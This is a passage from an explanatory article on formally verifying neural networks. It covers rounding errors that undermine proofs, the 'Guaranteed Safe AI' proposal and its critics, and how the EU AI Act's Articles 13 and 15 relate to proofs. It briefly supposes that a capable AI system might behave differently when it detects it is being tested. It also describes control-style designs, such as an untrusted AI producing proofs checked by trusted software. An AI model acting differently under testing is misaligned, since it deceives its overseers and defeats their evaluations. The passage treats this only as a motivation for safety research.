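Verifiers cannot yet follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the set at each layer from the activations of altered sentences. Such a set can miss activations that other rewordings would produce. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves the narrower claim that, for every input in a neighbourhood, an attention head gives most weight to a particular word.

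### What can fail outside the proof

Most proofs treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers round them. Consider a network that computes ReLU(x + 10^16) − 10^16 for x between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic the output equals x, so it is always positive. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, numbers near 10^16 are 2 apart, so the computer rounds x + 10^16 to 10^16 and the output is 0. If a positive output means class 1, a proof that the network assigns class 1 to all these inputs would be correct in exact arithmetic but wrong for every one of them on the computer.

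The order of operations can also affect the result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Reordering neurons therefore doesn't change a network's output in exact arithmetic, but it can slightly change the computed output. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks whose behavior depends on the order and precision of the arithmetic. These networks misled every verifier they tested.

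For ordinary networks, a proof can allow for rounding by showing that the margin exceeds the largest possible rounding error. That error is tiny for the two-neuron network, so a margin of 0.06 is ample. Large networks perform many more operations, often at lower precision, and the proof must cover the hardware that will run them. Gross and colleagues leave accounting for rounding error in their proofs to future work.

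A proof can also be correct but establish the wrong property. A classifier that gives every image the same class is robust at any radius. A lender could prove that small errors in an applicant's stated income never change a decision, even if the model refuses people because of where they live. The proof doesn't cover that harm unless the property being proved rules it out.

A network can also receive inputs outside the certified set. The two-neuron network gives class 1 whenever x1 = 1 and x2 is between 0 and 1. If a broken sensor reports x2 = −1.5, both neurons are off and the class is 0. The models that find the largest of four numbers avoid this problem because the proof covers every sequence they can receive. Systems that process photographs, speech or text have no comparable list of possible inputs.

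### Could advanced AI be provably safe?

Some researchers want to extend guarantees from a network's outputs to the effects of those outputs on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The guarantee can bound the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

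One argument for this approach is that tests cover only the situations someone tried, and a capable system might behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Another is that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people could have an untrusted AI system search for the proof and then check the result with a small program they trust.

The approach does not always require a proof about a huge network. An AI system could design a simple controller for a power grid, and engineers could verify the controller. A separate program could also block any proposed action that lacks a proof of safety. These designs partly answer the objection that verifiers handle only small networks, but the proof must then cover everything the simpler system can do.

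The model of the world is harder to justify. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that people cannot model or measure the physical world accurately enough to rule out the threats that matter most. For example, a proof that a laboratory machine never makes a dangerous molecule depends on a correct account of which molecules are dangerous. Supporters can reply that the model need not be exact if it allows for a wide range of possible effects. But if it allows for almost any effect, it may be impossible to prove that any useful action is safe.

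It can also be hard to specify what to prove. Engineers can state that a grid's voltage must stay within limits, but there is no agreed formula for "does not manipulate the user". Better AI could make proofs much easier to find without settling which properties to prove. The case for provable safety is therefore strongest for software and machines with clear limits, and much weaker for a general assistant that talks to people and acts on the open internet.

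### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 13 concerns transparency and Article 15 concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

| | Article 13 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Make the system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its outputs and use them properly | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |
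| Examples | Instructions that state the system's purpose, limits and tested accuracy, and, where applicable, information that helps explain outputs | Resilience to errors and faults, and measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples |
| Closest mathematical question | Explainability, but with no definition of a reason | Robustness, but with no norm or radius |

Neither article requires a mathematical proof. A company could offer a robustness certificate as evidence under Article 15, but it would still have to show that the chosen radius and inputs suit the system's actual use. A list of sufficient reasons could help with Article 13 if the people using the system can understand it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation does not have to name a set of features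 that forces the output.

These articles do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

No provision in the Act requires identifiability. Annex VII lets an official assessor examine a model's parameters in some cases, when other checks have proved insufficient, but this access does not show that the parameters are unique. Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, against attacks on confidentiality, which could include attempts to extract a model's weights. Identifiability can be a disadvantage for a company that wants to keep its weights secret, because the model's outputs may then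 contain enough information to reconstruct them.
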